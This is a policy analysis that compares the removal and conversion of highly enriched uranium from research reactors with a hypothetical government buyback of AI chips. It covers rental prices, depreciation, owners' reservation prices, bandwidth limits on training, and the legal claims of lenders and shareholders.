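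More than 70 reactors have converted to LEU worldwide, according to *Facts on research and implication of the conversion*, published by the operators of FRM II, a German research reactor that has not converted. The Kyoto University Critical Assembly converted recently. Two of its cores now run on LEU just under the 20% enrichment limit, according to NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025), and the university still has its research facility.

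Some operators shut down their reactors instead of converting them to LEU. Owners converted two of the seven HEU-fueled SLOWPOKE reactors, a small Canadian design, and decommissioned the other five. NNSA's total of 111 facilities includes both conversions and shutdowns, so it overstates how often owners kept their service by switching to LEU. Isotope producers are a clearer example of continued service, since they gave up HEU and kept supplying hospitals. An American law had set a goal of phasing out this use of HEU worldwide by 2020, and the industry largely met that goal.

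### The reactors still waiting for a fuel

High-performance reactors have been much harder to convert. Staff at FRM II list eight of them outside Russia that use 93% enriched fuel: five in the United States and one each in Belgium, France and Germany. No reactor of this type has converted. Their cores are so compact that the extra uranium needed at lower enrichment won't fit unless the fuel is much denser, and engineers have been trying to develop such a fuel for decades.

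The growing list of reactors doesn't fully explain why the American conversion program's deadline kept slipping. Between 2010 and 2014 the list stayed at 200 reactors, but the deadline moved from 2020 to 2035, according to figures that the National Academies collected.

Uranium metal is dense enough, but it swells under irradiation and can damage the metal cladding that keeps radioactive material in. Adding molybdenum makes the uranium more stable. European researchers first worked mainly on "dispersion" fuel, which has grains of the alloy scattered through aluminum. When they tested it in Belgium's BR2 reactor in 2003, large voids formed around the grains, and the plates began to swell at about 2 × 10²¹ fissions per cubic centimeter. Coatings and additives raised the limit to 4.7 × 10²¹, but the target was 6.8 × 10²¹.

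FRM II, which belongs to the Technical University of Munich (TUM), was counting on this kind of fuel. Its history since then looks like this:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | The operating license requires a switch to fuel of no more than 50% enrichment by the end of 2010, if a suitable one exists |
| 2004 | The reactor starts up on HEU; late in the year, test plates of the planned fuel swell and burst |
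| 2010 | The deadline passes, and the German government extends it to 2018 |
| About 2013 | Improved plates also prove inadequate |
| 2020 | The reactor shuts down for unrelated reasons |
| 2023 | TUM chooses a solid uranium-molybdenum alloy that would allow enrichment below 20% |
| December 2025 | TUM announces that two LEU plates have survived irradiation in BR2 |
| November 2026 | The manufacturer, Framatome, announces the first two plates in their final dimensions, made of depleted uranium |
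| 2028 | Planned irradiation of a test assembly containing LEU |

The 2025 result was the first good one after a series of materials had failed, as TUM's *Important fuel test for FRM II successful* (2025) acknowledges. The depleted uranium plates will never go into the reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (2026). They show only that Framatome can make the shape. The Munich newspaper Abendzeitung's *Sechs Jahre Stillstand am Forschungsreaktor Garching* puts usable fuel in the early 2030s, some 20 years after the original deadline. One round of design, manufacture, irradiation and examination takes four to six years, and each round depends on the results of the last, so a failed test causes a long delay.

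The delay in converting FRM II was partly Bavaria's choice. Argonne National Laboratory had proposed an LEU design for the reactor eight years before it started up, but Bavaria wanted HEU. It later insisted that a conversion reduce the reactor's performance by less than 5% and leave the structure of the core unchanged. The operators now expect the scientific instruments to lose an average of up to 10% of their neutrons. The two percentages may not measure quite the same thing, but the search for a fuel would probably have been easier if Bavaria had been willing to accept a larger loss.

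American pressure on FRM II was also weaker because the reactor got its fuel from Russia. A 1992 law allows US exports of HEU only to operators that have agreed to convert when they can.

Critics think TUM is still stalling. The university had to apply for a conversion license by the end of 2025, and its staff say they did so as planned. According to *Forschungsreaktor in Bayern*, a report in the German newspaper taz, the application was just a letter with no technical documents, and the Bavarian government would not give a timetable. In 2024 judges found that the duty to convert applies only once the new fuel is developed, qualified and industrially available, as reported by MLZ, the research partnership that uses the reactor. Until then, the owner can lawfully keep using HEU.

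FRM II hasn't produced neutrons since 2020. It closed because of the pandemic, then had several incidents, and its operators are now waiting for a replacement part they ordered in 2013. The Greens in the Bavarian parliament want the reactor to stay shut until it has fuel enriched to at most 50%. But scientists are waiting to use the reactor, and some companies have already signed contracts. An owner who expects to need HEU again may keep it through years of not using it.

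Conversion is moving slowly at other difficult reactors. In September 2026 the operator of BR2 submitted a safety assessment to Belgian regulators for running on lower-enriched fuel (gHale, 2026, *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel*). In the United States, officials were still discussing in June how to qualify a fuel for reactors at MIT, the University of Missouri and the federal standards institute, according to the notice for NRC's *Closed Meeting with DOE NNSA on HEU to LEU Conversion* (2026). The Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho would be especially hard to do without. GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, describes it as the only American reactor able to meet the Navy's needs for testing fuel and materials, and officials expect to need that kind of reactor until the mid-2080s.

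Usefulness is only one cause of delay. Norway wants to get rid of its HEU but still has it. South Africa keeps a stock as a tool of its disarmament diplomacy. Russia has more than half of the world's HEU-fueled reactors and has been slow to close or convert them. But the high-performance reactors support the idea that removal is slower where an owner still needs the material. Governments also wrote an exception for such owners into their commitments. In 2009 the UN Security Council asked states to minimize civilian HEU only as far as is "technically and economically feasible".

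### What chip owners would give up

An AI chip has many more uses than a fuel plate. The chips that train a model can also run it for customers, a stage called deployment, which Sastry and colleagues describe as running many copies of the same model. Many AI chips descend from graphics processors and can also do scientific computing unrelated to AI, such as simulating molecules or the weather. A government that bought such a chip to prevent one use would also take away all the others.

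Outsiders can't easily establish how much each use accounts for. Sales figures don't show what the chips do after installation. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's total use is already very uncertain, and dividing it between training and serving would add more guesswork. A government planning a buyback would need the owners' internal records.

It would also have to be careful with utilization figures, because "utilization" can mean either the share of hours in which a chip has work to do or the share of its peak speed that it reaches while working. Chips that run at 40% of their peak may be busy all day, losing the rest of their speed to things like waiting for data, so their owner couldn't give up 60% of them without losing output. Idle hours are closer to spare capacity, although a company may need those chips when demand peaks. The share of peak speed also matters to inspectors. Unless they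 know how fast a declared job should run, an owner could exaggerate how long it took and use the spare time for something else.

Reliable figures are lacking, but a hypothetical case shows how the effect of a ban on large training runs depends on how a company uses its chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100-equivalents and uses 30,000 for large training runs and 70,000 for serving customers. A full buyback removes all 100,000. The ban affects at most 30,000, and fewer if the company can move some of them to serving. With the proportions reversed, the ban affects up to 70,000. The count of affected chips also understates the harm to a company whose business depends on releasing better models, since it would have no new models to serve.

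### Could owners keep the service without the large training runs?

LEU worked because reactors could still produce neutrons with it, and it removed most of the bomb risk. A similar substitute for chips would have to let owners keep serving models, running small experiments and doing scientific work, but prevent large training runs. Scher (2025) proposes roughly this division for chips in monitored facilities in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft treaty.

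Scher suggests enforcing it by dividing a data center into groups of, say, 64 chips and limiting the bandwidth between them. In a common training method, separate groups of chips process different data and exchange updates to the model after every step, whereas serving needs very little communication between groups.

A worked example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose 1,024 H100-equivalents, in 16 groups of 64, train a model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. Each step processes 4 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so:

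- One step takes 6 × 70 billion × 4 million, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The chips finish it in 1.6 seconds.
- The update contains 70 billion numbers of two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes. Over a link of one gigabit per second, sending it takes about 19 minutes.

The chips would work for less than two seconds and then sit idle for 19 minutes. Serving would hardly be affected, because the same link can carry about 125 million characters of text per second, and 64 chips running this model could generate perhaps 2 million.

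Developers could respond by exchanging updates less often. If the groups exchanged them only once every 500 steps, they would compute for about 14 minutes between transfers and be busy more than 40% of the time. Whether the resulting model would be as good is an open research question, and Scher lists progress in this kind of distributed training among the unsolved problems with his idea.

Group size is another problem, because a single group of 64 could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months without communicating outside the group. The same group would need about 50 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so bandwidth limits are much more promising for a rule aimed at very large runs than for the limit in the draft treaty.

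The line between training and serving is also less clear than the line at 20% enrichment. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which resembles serving. An operator who has switched to LEU can't turn it back into HEU without an enrichment plant, but a data center could undo a bandwidth limit by changing its cables or settings. Inspectors would have to keep coming back unless the limit were built into the chip.

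Still, most owners would lose far less under a rule like this than by giving up their chips. Sastry and colleagues favor exempting small-scale AI and non-AI computing from controls, which would spare university laboratories and most ordinary businesses. They caution that some specialized models need little computing power but could still be dangerous, for instance in military use. Neither a buyback of large clusters nor a limit on large training runs would stop those models.

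The division between training and serving also depends on which models already exist. Scher said in August 2025 that his rules could allow serving because, to his knowledge, nobody had yet trained a dangerous model. A government starting later would have to make that judgment again. If a dangerous model were already in circulation, running it would be dangerous too, and inspectors would have to check which models the chips were serving as well as whether they were training new ones.

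## What price would an owner accept as chips age?

Uranium-235 decays so slowly that age hardly affects what HEU is worth. Over 20 years, 500 metric tons of weapons-grade uranium would lose about 9 grams of uranium-235. The price of HEU depends mostly on its condition and on what it can be made into. Fresh HEU can be made into power-station fuel by downblending, or mixing it with uranium of lower enrichment until it is LEU.

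Irradiated research fuel is often a liability. It contains radioactive fission products, so it needs shielding and guards, and a small institute has no plant for recovering the uranium. The holder's reservation price, the lowest payment it would accept for giving up the fuel, may be below zero, meaning it would pay someone to take the fuel away. NNSA mentioned no payment to Venezuela's institute for its leftover fuel.

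A working AI chip can earn money every hour, and its earnings next year are uncertain. This makes it harder to price than either kind of uranium.

### How Washington and Moscow priced 500 tons

The largest HEU purchase drew on Russia's weapons program, not civilian sites. In February 1993 Russia agreed to downblend 500 tons of HEU over 20 years and sell the resulting LEU for use in American power stations. *Energy from Bombs* (Timbie 2004) gives a State Department insider's account of the deal. The buyer was the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which the American government then owned, and the seller was Tenex, a Russian state company. They settled the price last, at $82.10 per separative work unit (SWU), a measure of the effort it takes to enrich uranium.

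Power companies usually buy natural uranium from a mine and pay someone else to enrich it, so the uranium and the enrichment in LEU are priced separately. Enrichment made up about two thirds of the value. At full pace, Russia turned 30 tons of HEU a year into 915 tons of LEU and received about $450 million for the enrichment, plus natural uranium worth about $250 million. The total was roughly $23,000 per kilogram of HEU, or $650,000 for one significant quantity at 90% enrichment.

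Diluting the HEU was a wasteful way to make fuel. To meet fuel standards, Russia blended it with specially enriched uranium, and making a year's supply of that uranium took about 4 million SWU. The finished LEU contained only 5.5 million SWU. Timbie concludes that the process makes economic sense only as a way to eliminate weapons material.

Russia soon went unpaid for a third of what it delivered. American producers had brought a trade case against cheap Soviet uranium in 1991, and the settlement barred Russia from selling natural uranium in the United States while the price was below $13 a pound. USEC had no use for the uranium either, so it piled up. By the end of 1998, Russia's shipments were 9 tons of HEU behind schedule. Congress provided $325 million to buy two years' worth of the uranium, and in March 1999 three Western companies took options to buy most of the rest at a price linked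 to the market.

USEC and Tenex fixed the enrichment price for 1997–2001, with increases for inflation. The price USEC could get for new sales then fell, but by 2001 it was still paying about $90 per SWU. In 1999 USEC asked the government for compensation, but it dropped the request after officials began interviewing possible replacements for the company. It later refused to order the 2002 shipments until it had a new contract, according to the Arms Control Association. The new terms set each year's price at a discount to a market index averaged over three years, and allowed adjustments so that Russia would receive at least $7.5 billion by 2013.

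The price of natural uranium moved the other way, but again the side losing from a fixed price wanted to reopen it. Cameco, one of the Western buyers, had a price set in 2001, when uranium sold for about $10 a pound. After uranium rose to about $60, Tenex asked for new terms. According to World Nuclear News' *New price structure agreed for Russian HEU*, Cameco would pay a market-based price from 2011 on everything beyond the first 0.4 million pounds a year.

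USEC called the whole purchase an $8 billion program (OHS Online, *Final Shipment Completes Megatons to Megawatts Program*, 2013). Tenex reported more than $13 billion in foreign currency earnings (Interfax, *USEC makes final payment under HEU-LEU agreement with Russia*, 2014). The gap probably comes mostly from the natural uranium, which USEC stopped paying for after 1996. Pavlov and Rybachenkov, in *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal*, put Russia's total revenue at up to $17 billion, compared with the $12 billion expected at the start.

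Even so, some Russian critics said the price should have been ten times higher. Russia sold only HEU it had already decided it didn't need for weapons, and it declined to extend the deal because it wanted the remaining surplus for its own nuclear industry.

### What chips have cost since 2023

In April 2026 an H100 cost $25,000 to $40,000 and a server with eight of them $200,000 to $320,000, according to GMI Cloud's *2026 Cost of Renting or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026). GMI Cloud rents out chips and was arguing that most customers should rent, so it had some reason to quote high purchase prices.

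Rents vary with the seller and the length of the contract. In July 2026 an hour on an H100 cost from $1.38 to $12.29, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). Following one price series over time is safer than comparing prices from different series.

H100 rents fell a long way between the chip's launch in 2023 and late 2025. Amazon cut its H100 price by about 44% in June 2025 alone, according to IntuitionLabs, and smaller clouds charged as little as $1.49 an hour by the end of that year. Anyone extrapolating from those years would have expected H100s to be very cheap by now.

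Instead, rents rose. The table shows the H100 and the B200, from Nvidia's next generation. The figures come from four series:

- SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) tracks one-year contracts.
- The data firm Silicon Data tracks rental rates, which *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news report, summarizes.
- Tunguz cites an index from another data firm, Ornn.
- Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* gives list prices at Nebius, a specialist AI cloud.

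| Chip | Series | Earlier price per hour | Later price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | SemiAnalysis, one-year contract | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) |
| H100 | Silicon Data | Just under $2 (January 2026) | Close to $3 (August 2026) |
| H100 | Nebius, on demand | $3.85 (September 2026) | $4.50 (October 2026) |
| B200 | Silicon Data | Just under $5 (January 2026) | $5.50–5.80 (August 2026) |
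| B200 | Ornn | $2.31 (early March 2026) | $4.95 (six weeks later) |
| B200 | Nebius, on demand | $7.15 (September 2026) | $8.50 (October 2026) |

Silicon Data and Ornn disagree about what a B200 cost to rent early in the year, but both show the price rising. According to Ornn, rental prices rose 35% for the H100 and 120% for the B200 between January and late October, and even the six-year-old A100 became more expensive to rent. The press got these figures through the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

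SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand from coding agents and from image and video generation, and to a memory shortage that made new servers expensive and delayed some data centers. AI developers also renewed their old clusters instead of releasing them. Some H100 customers renewed at the rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis helps arrange chip rentals, so it isn't neutral, but the other series also show the rise.

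### Six years in the accounts

Companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it. This is depreciation, and a longer expected life means a smaller yearly expense and a higher reported profit. A $30,000 chip costs $5,000 a year over six years but $10,000 a year over three. Sean (2026), in *GPU Depreciation Explained*, collected the lives that companies gave in their latest annual reports:

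| Company | Expected life of servers | Most recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, or five for some | Some cut from six to five in January 2025 |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Most raised to 5.5 in January 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None stated |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None stated |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Raised from five in 2023 |

On the same day, Amazon shortened the useful life it assumes when depreciating equipment, and Meta lengthened the one it uses. Amazon attributed its change to the pace of AI development. The change reduced Amazon's 2025 net income by $1.0 billion, while Meta's change increased its net income by $2.59 billion.

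The investor Michael Burry has argued since 2025 that companies depreciate AI chips over too many years, mainly because Nvidia releases a new generation every 12 to 18 months. He estimates that companies could understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026). Hashrate Index reports that he put a chip's economic life at two to three years. Analysts writing for SiliconANGLE (2025) disagreed and expected about five, while the head of the cloud company Scaleway told ARPU that he assumes three.

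Rental prices in 2026 are evidence against the shortest estimates of chips' useful life. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier, and that Meta would probably keep using chips after it had fully depreciated them (Feeley, 2026, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*). Zuckerberg has an interest in the answer because Meta owns a great many of these chips.

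Burry replies in Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Nvidia, AI Infrastructure Expansion Mirroring 1960s Computer Leasing Bubble* that high rents reflect shortages of memory and power rather than the chips' durability. He expects rents on old chips to drop once those shortages ease and Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips arrive in volume. He points to the computer-leasing companies of 1968, which depreciated their machines over eight years while IBM used four. The machines lasted, but rents collapsed when IBM launched a new line, and by 1970 the companies' shares had fallen about 80%.

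Burry also objects to a chart that Nvidia showed investors, based on Silicon Data's work, in which old chips keep much of their value. He says the chart shows projected rental income over eight years rather than actual resale prices. The same criticism may apply to Silicon Data's claim, repeated in Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore*, that a B200 is worth 158% of its original price.

The investor Ken Griffin expects prices to go into "freefall" if supply ever exceeds demand, according to IBTimes UK's *'Freefall': Ken Griffin's GPU Warning Gets Blunt Backing From Michael Burry*. His reason is that renting out an installed chip for another hour costs little, so owners with idle chips would keep cutting prices to rent them out.

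Burry was wrong if he expected old chips to be nearly worthless by 2026. But even SemiAnalysis, which expects rents to keep rising, attributes the rise partly to the memory shortage, which will eventually end. A government planning a buyback can't assume that rents will rise or that they will fall.

### The reservation price of one H100

An owner who keeps a chip gets its future rent, minus the cost of running it, and can sell it at the end. Money that arrives later is worth less than money now, so the owner discounts it. The reservation price R is therefore

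R = Σ (rentₜ − costₜ) / (1 + d)ᵗ + S / (1 + d)ᵀ

where the sum runs over each remaining year t from 1 to T, d is the yearly discount rate and S is the resale value at the end.

The formula includes neither what the owner paid for the chip nor its book value. A fully depreciated chip can still have a high reservation price. But a manager may be reluctant to sell a chip below its book value and report a loss.

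For example, an H100 might rent for $2.70 an hour in the coming year, which fits the recent Silicon Data range. If the owner rents it out for 8,000 hours a year and spends $8,000 a year on power, space, networking and staff, the chip would earn $13,600 after costs in that year. The example also assumes a 10% discount rate, five more years of use, and a resale value equal to the last year's earnings.

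Five more years of use is plausible for a chip bought in 2023. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google Cloud retired its last P100 chips nine years after their launch. It also cites a replacement rate of 0.82% a year for H100s at one research center, but that rate is based on only about two replacements among 608 chips over 146 days.

The table gives the reservation price now and in later years, as the chip's remaining life shrinks:

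| Rent after the first year | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 25% a year | $23,000 | $12,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Falls 15% a year | $34,000 | $24,000 | $16,000 | $10,000 |
| Stays flat | $60,000 | $52,000 | $44,000 | $35,000 |
| Rises 10% a year | $83,000 | $77,000 | $69,000 | $58,000 |

On the 25% path, rent falls below running costs in the fifth year, so the owner switches the chip off after four years and gets nothing for it.

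These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If running costs were $12,800 a year instead of $8,000, the flat-rent price would drop from $60,000 to about $39,000. The price on the 15% path is closest to what GMI Cloud says a new H100 costs, perhaps because buyers expect rents to fall or because the example sets running costs too low.

An owner who can replace the chip also has no reason to hold out for $60,000. GMI Cloud gives a delivery time of six to 12 months. Between $47,000 and $54,000 would cover a new H100 at $40,000 and the earnings lost while waiting. A large buyback would push up prices and lengthen the wait, though, so the most an owner would need would rise as the government bought more chips.

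One Chinese asking price is closer to the flat-rent case. In September 2026, a seller in China asked 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server, equal to 40 months' rent at the highest rate in the Yangtze River Delta, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*. At the example's rent, 40 months would come to $72,000 per chip. This is only a single asking price, and American export controls restrict the Chinese market.

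A month later a Chinese provider offered a five-year lease at 84,000 yuan per server per month, slightly less than the 87,000 yuan in another quote for a one-year lease. *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*, from Shanghai Metals Market, reports that no deal had closed. If a customer accepts, that will be better evidence that people expect rents to hold, because a customer expecting a sharp fall would not commit for five years at nearly today's price.

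### When a fixed offer works

If a government made a one-time offer of $30,000 for each H100, an owner who expects rents to fall 25% a year should accept at once. An owner who expects rents to fall 15% a year would refuse today but accept the same offer a year from now. With flat rents, $30,000 becomes attractive in the fourth year, and with rising rents in the fifth, when the chip has little life left.

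An offer with no deadline works much less well. If the owner can collect $30,000 at any time, waiting a year costs only the interest on that money, which is $3,000 at 10%. The owner gains by keeping the chip for as long as it earns more than that a year. Even if rents fall 25% a year, the owner would keep it for three years, earn about $26,000 after costs, and then sell the government a chip worth $1,000 for $30,000. A government could avoid this by setting a deadline that owners believe, or by lowering the offer on a published schedule.

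Owners would also accept different prices for the same chip. If an owner can rent out an H100 for only 4,000 hours a year and the running costs stay the same, the flat-rent reservation price is about $12,000. An owner who is short of cash and discounts future income at 20% would accept about $46,000 instead of $60,000. The first sellers would probably be owners with idle or older chips, expensive power, or low expectations for future rents.

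Some of the owners who most need cash may not be free to sell. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that three AI cloud companies, CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, have loan agreements that forbid them to sell their chip servers in the ordinary course of business. A buyback from these companies would also have to satisfy their lenders.

Leading AI developers and the clouds that serve them would probably sell last. Developers sign four- or five-year contracts for clusters of at least 50 megawatts, which is about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips according to SemiAnalysis. Losing a cluster could delay a developer's next model, so the chips are worth more to the developer than the rent. A voluntary buyback would therefore start with scattered and half-idle chips, while the clusters best suited to large training runs stayed in use.

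Even the easy nuclear removals reduced the danger directly, because highly enriched uranium from a closed reactor is as useful to a bomb maker as uranium of the same enrichment from an operating one. Buying a few idle chips reduces the danger much less, unless someone would otherwise have gathered them into a hidden cluster.

### Cheap chips can still be dangerous

A chip's rental price can fall by half while its speed stays the same. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make models trained at their FLOP limit more capable, perhaps much more capable, even before their proposed agreement takes effect.

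How much this matters depends on the rate of progress. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every year, then three years from now 125 H100s could produce the same capability as 1,000 can today, in the same time. It would take about 350 if the computation halves every two years, and about 44 if it halves every eight months.

The 1,000 chips would cost $23 million today at their reservation price. With both the one-year halving and the 25% fall in rents, the 125 chips that could do the same work in three years would cost about $125,000. Falling prices make a buyback cheaper, but they help anyone assembling a secret cluster even more.

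The software progress that makes an old chip more dangerous could also raise the price its owner will ask. According to Multiplayer.it, Elon Musk argues that better software makes old chips more valuable by getting more useful work out of them, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said they might last eight years or more. Both men profit from that view, but rental prices in 2026 are consistent with it.

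### Would it be cheaper to wait?

A government might pay less for the same computing power by waiting, but the saving depends on how rents change. On the 25% path, two million H100s would cost $46 billion now and about $9 billion in two years. With flat rents, the saving is only about a quarter. Rents can also rise, and a government that had waited from October 2025 to March 2026 would have faced one-year rents 38% higher.

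In the meantime, the chips could still be used to train models. In two years, 2 million H100s could perform more than 10²⁹ FLOP, enough for over 100,000 training runs at the limit in the draft treaty. A later buyback would not remove the models already trained on them.

The stock of chips would also grow. If a government wants to buy a tenth of all chips and the price falls 25% a year, growth in the stock of a third a year would keep the total cost the same. Broadcom's shipments of Google chips in the third quarter of 2026 equaled a tenth of all AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Four such quarters would add 40% to that total from one designer.

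Waiting makes more sense for chips about to leave a large data center. While a chip is there, inspectors have a good chance of finding it, and the owner earns money from it. Once retired, it may go to a second-hand dealer and then to an unrecorded buyer. A government that slightly outbid the dealers at that point could buy the chip cheaply, before it became hard to trace. Buying it then would not affect the large training runs it had already been part of.

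### The bill for a tenth of the stock

Buying back a tenth of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would mean buying about 2 million. At GMI Cloud's price for a new H100, they would cost between $50 billion and $80 billion. At the reservation prices in the example, they would cost $46 billion if rents fell 25% a year, $120 billion if rents stayed flat and about $165 billion if rents rose. These figures are rough because much of the stock is other chips, whose price per unit of computing power differs.

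Even $50 billion is about 1,300 times what Congress gave NNSA's removal subprogram for 2026 and nearly three times the most Russia may have earned from 20 years of selling downblended uranium. But it is less than Nvidia's data-center revenue in a single quarter of 2026, which was $89.0 billion according to Duprey.

The price difference is just as large for the amount that matters to security. The Russian deal cost about $650,000 for each significant quantity of HEU. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, which could break the draft treaty's training limit in 12 days, would cost $25 million to $40 million new.

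The government might not bear the whole cost. USEC resold the Russian uranium to power companies, and its successor Centrus Energy says the purchase cost taxpayers nothing, although that leaves out the $325 million from Congress. Chips could likewise keep earning money from permitted work if they were kept in a monitored cluster instead of destroyed.

Monitored hosting would be cheaper still, since the owner would need compensation only for the move and the restrictions. If these cut a chip's value by a fifth, the payment would be about $7,000 per H100 with rents falling 15% a year and $12,000 with flat rents. For 2 million chips, that is $14 billion to $24 billion, more than USEC spent on Russia's uranium over two decades.

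## Who can agree to hand the stock over?

A government that offers a good price will still get nothing if the other side has no power to sell. Nuclear removal teams usually dealt with a state, which could order its own institute to pack the uranium. A company that runs AI chips may need its lenders' permission to sell them, and it may have promised their output to a customer for years to come. Most of those claims can be settled with money, unlike the dispute between Washington and Belarus.

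### Governments, institutes and a few companies

Most research reactors abroad belong to a state institute or a public university. The host government agrees the terms of a removal with the United States or Russia, and the institute carries them out. In 2005 Presidents Bush and Putin agreed that their countries would supply LEU for any American- or Russian-designed reactor whose operator was willing to convert, and that the old HEU would go back to the country it came from. NNSA paid Russia to help retrieve Russian fuel from countries such as Poland, Serbia and Ukraine, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

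The supplier often keeps some say over the material. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act generally requires countries that import American nuclear material to keep it under safeguards and to get American consent before transferring or reprocessing it. The United States can demand the material back if the country explodes a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It can't demand the return of HEU merely because it now regrets the export, so even the supplier has to negotiate an ordinary removal.

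Some reactor owners are private companies. General Atomics ran research reactors at its San Diego site from 1958 until the 1990s, and General Electric built a small HEU-fueled reactor at Vallecitos, California. But these companies need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and since 1986 the NRC has required such licensees to switch to LEU once a suitable fuel exists and the federal government pays for the conversion. A private reactor owner therefore has much less freedom to refuse than the owner of a warehouse full of servers, who needs no federal license to keep them.

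States that hold material don't always agree quickly. The United States pressed Ukraine for nearly two decades to give up its HEU, and the last of it left only in 2012. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies credits the removal to political pressure from the Nuclear Security Summits, where heads of government made public commitments.

### Belarus and its hundred kilograms

Belarus inherited its HEU from the Soviet Union, and much of it was at the Sosny nuclear research site. In April 2010 President Alexander Lukashenko, who had not been invited to that month's nuclear summit in Washington, announced that he had hundreds of kilograms of HEU and was open to talks about it (Pozirk, *Łukašenka's bargaining chips for Washington*, 2026).

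That December his foreign minister and Hillary Clinton, then US Secretary of State, said Belarus would eliminate its whole stock by 2012. The joint statement, which Golan-Vilella quotes in *Belarus Agrees to Give Up HEU Stockpile*, promised American technical and financial help. Belarus would also receive LEU fuel in exchange, and South Korea was willing to invite it to the 2012 summit if it gave up the stock as promised. About 85 kg of HEU had gone to Russia in the preceding weeks.

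Less than three weeks after the statement, Lukashenko's police broke up a protest against election fraud and arrested hundreds of people, including several presidential candidates. The United States later imposed new economic sanctions. On 19 August 2011 the Belarusian foreign ministry told BelTA, the state news agency, that in response it was freezing both the fuel exchange and an American-backed business degree at the state university. The ministry said shipments would resume "once sanctions are dropped", according to the Belarusian news site UDF.by.

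Pomper's *Bringing Belarus Back to the Table* (2011) reports that nearly 100 kg of fresh HEU remained at Sosny, including 40 kg at 90% enrichment, which is about 1.4 significant quantities. Estimates of the whole stock vary. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Belarus suspends HEU removal talks with the United States* (2011) gives a reported total of about 230 kg at the time of the deal. Subtracting the 85 kg would leave about 145 kg, more than Pomper's figure, perhaps because his covers only fresh fuel.

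Fifteen years later, the uranium is still part of a wider negotiation. In March 2026, after meeting an American envoy, Lukashenko said that the IAEA knew where the material was and that he had asked for nothing in return, according to Infobae's *Lukashenko prevé un "gran acuerdo" con EEUU un día después de reunirse* (2026). In September he offered to discuss "nuclear materials" along with sanctions, embassies and potash fertilizer sales. The Kyiv Independent expected the envoy's next meeting to cover political prisoners as well (*US envoy arrives in Belarus as US seeks prisoner releases*, 2026).

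Russia's large sale of HEU to the United States brought in roughly $23,000 per kilogram. At that rate, 100 kg would sell for $2.3 million, and the real figure would be lower because much of the Belarusian material is less enriched. Sanctions relief is worth far more to Lukashenko. Obama administration officials tried to keep sanctions separate from the uranium, but Pomper judged that Lukashenko had little inclination to give up his leverage. A higher cash offer would probably not have changed his mind.

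### Five claims on one cluster

A commercial chip cluster can involve five separate parties, but some companies fill several of these roles. Google, for example, owns its chips, runs many of its own data centers and uses much of the computing power.

| Party | What it has | How it could hold up a sale |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Title to the chips | Refuse the price |
| Lessor | Title, if the cloud company only leases the chips | Refuse to end the lease or sell |
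| Lender with a lien | A claim on the chips until the owner repays the loan | Refuse to release the chips |
| Data center operator | The building, power and cooling | Demand rent for the rest of the contract |
| Cloud customer | A right to computing time | Sue for breach of contract |

One of the best-documented loans against AI chips is the $2.3 billion that CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company, raised in August 2023 from lenders led by the investment firms Magnetar Capital and Blackstone. According to the prospectus for CoreWeave's 2025 stock market listing, the borrower was a subsidiary created for the loan. The lenders took security over substantially all of the subsidiary's assets, and CoreWeave guaranteed the debt.

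A government that wanted those servers would need a release from CoreWeave's lenders as well as a price agreed with its management. Under most American states' commercial law, a lender's claim on goods follows them to the buyer unless the lender agreed to release them. The law protects people who buy from a dealer in the ordinary course of business, but a cloud company's servers are its equipment, not goods it has for sale. In large loans of this kind, a majority of the lenders can usually waive a restriction on selling some equipment, but releasing all the collateral usually requires every lender's consent. Repaying the loan would end the lenders' claim, although they might charge a fee for early repayment.

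Shareholders might also have to approve a sale. CoreWeave is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law requires a shareholder vote when a company sells all or substantially all of its assets. Selling one cluster would not normally require a vote. Google's board could approve the sale of a tenth of the company's chips by itself, but a small cloud company would need its shareholders' approval to sell all its chips.

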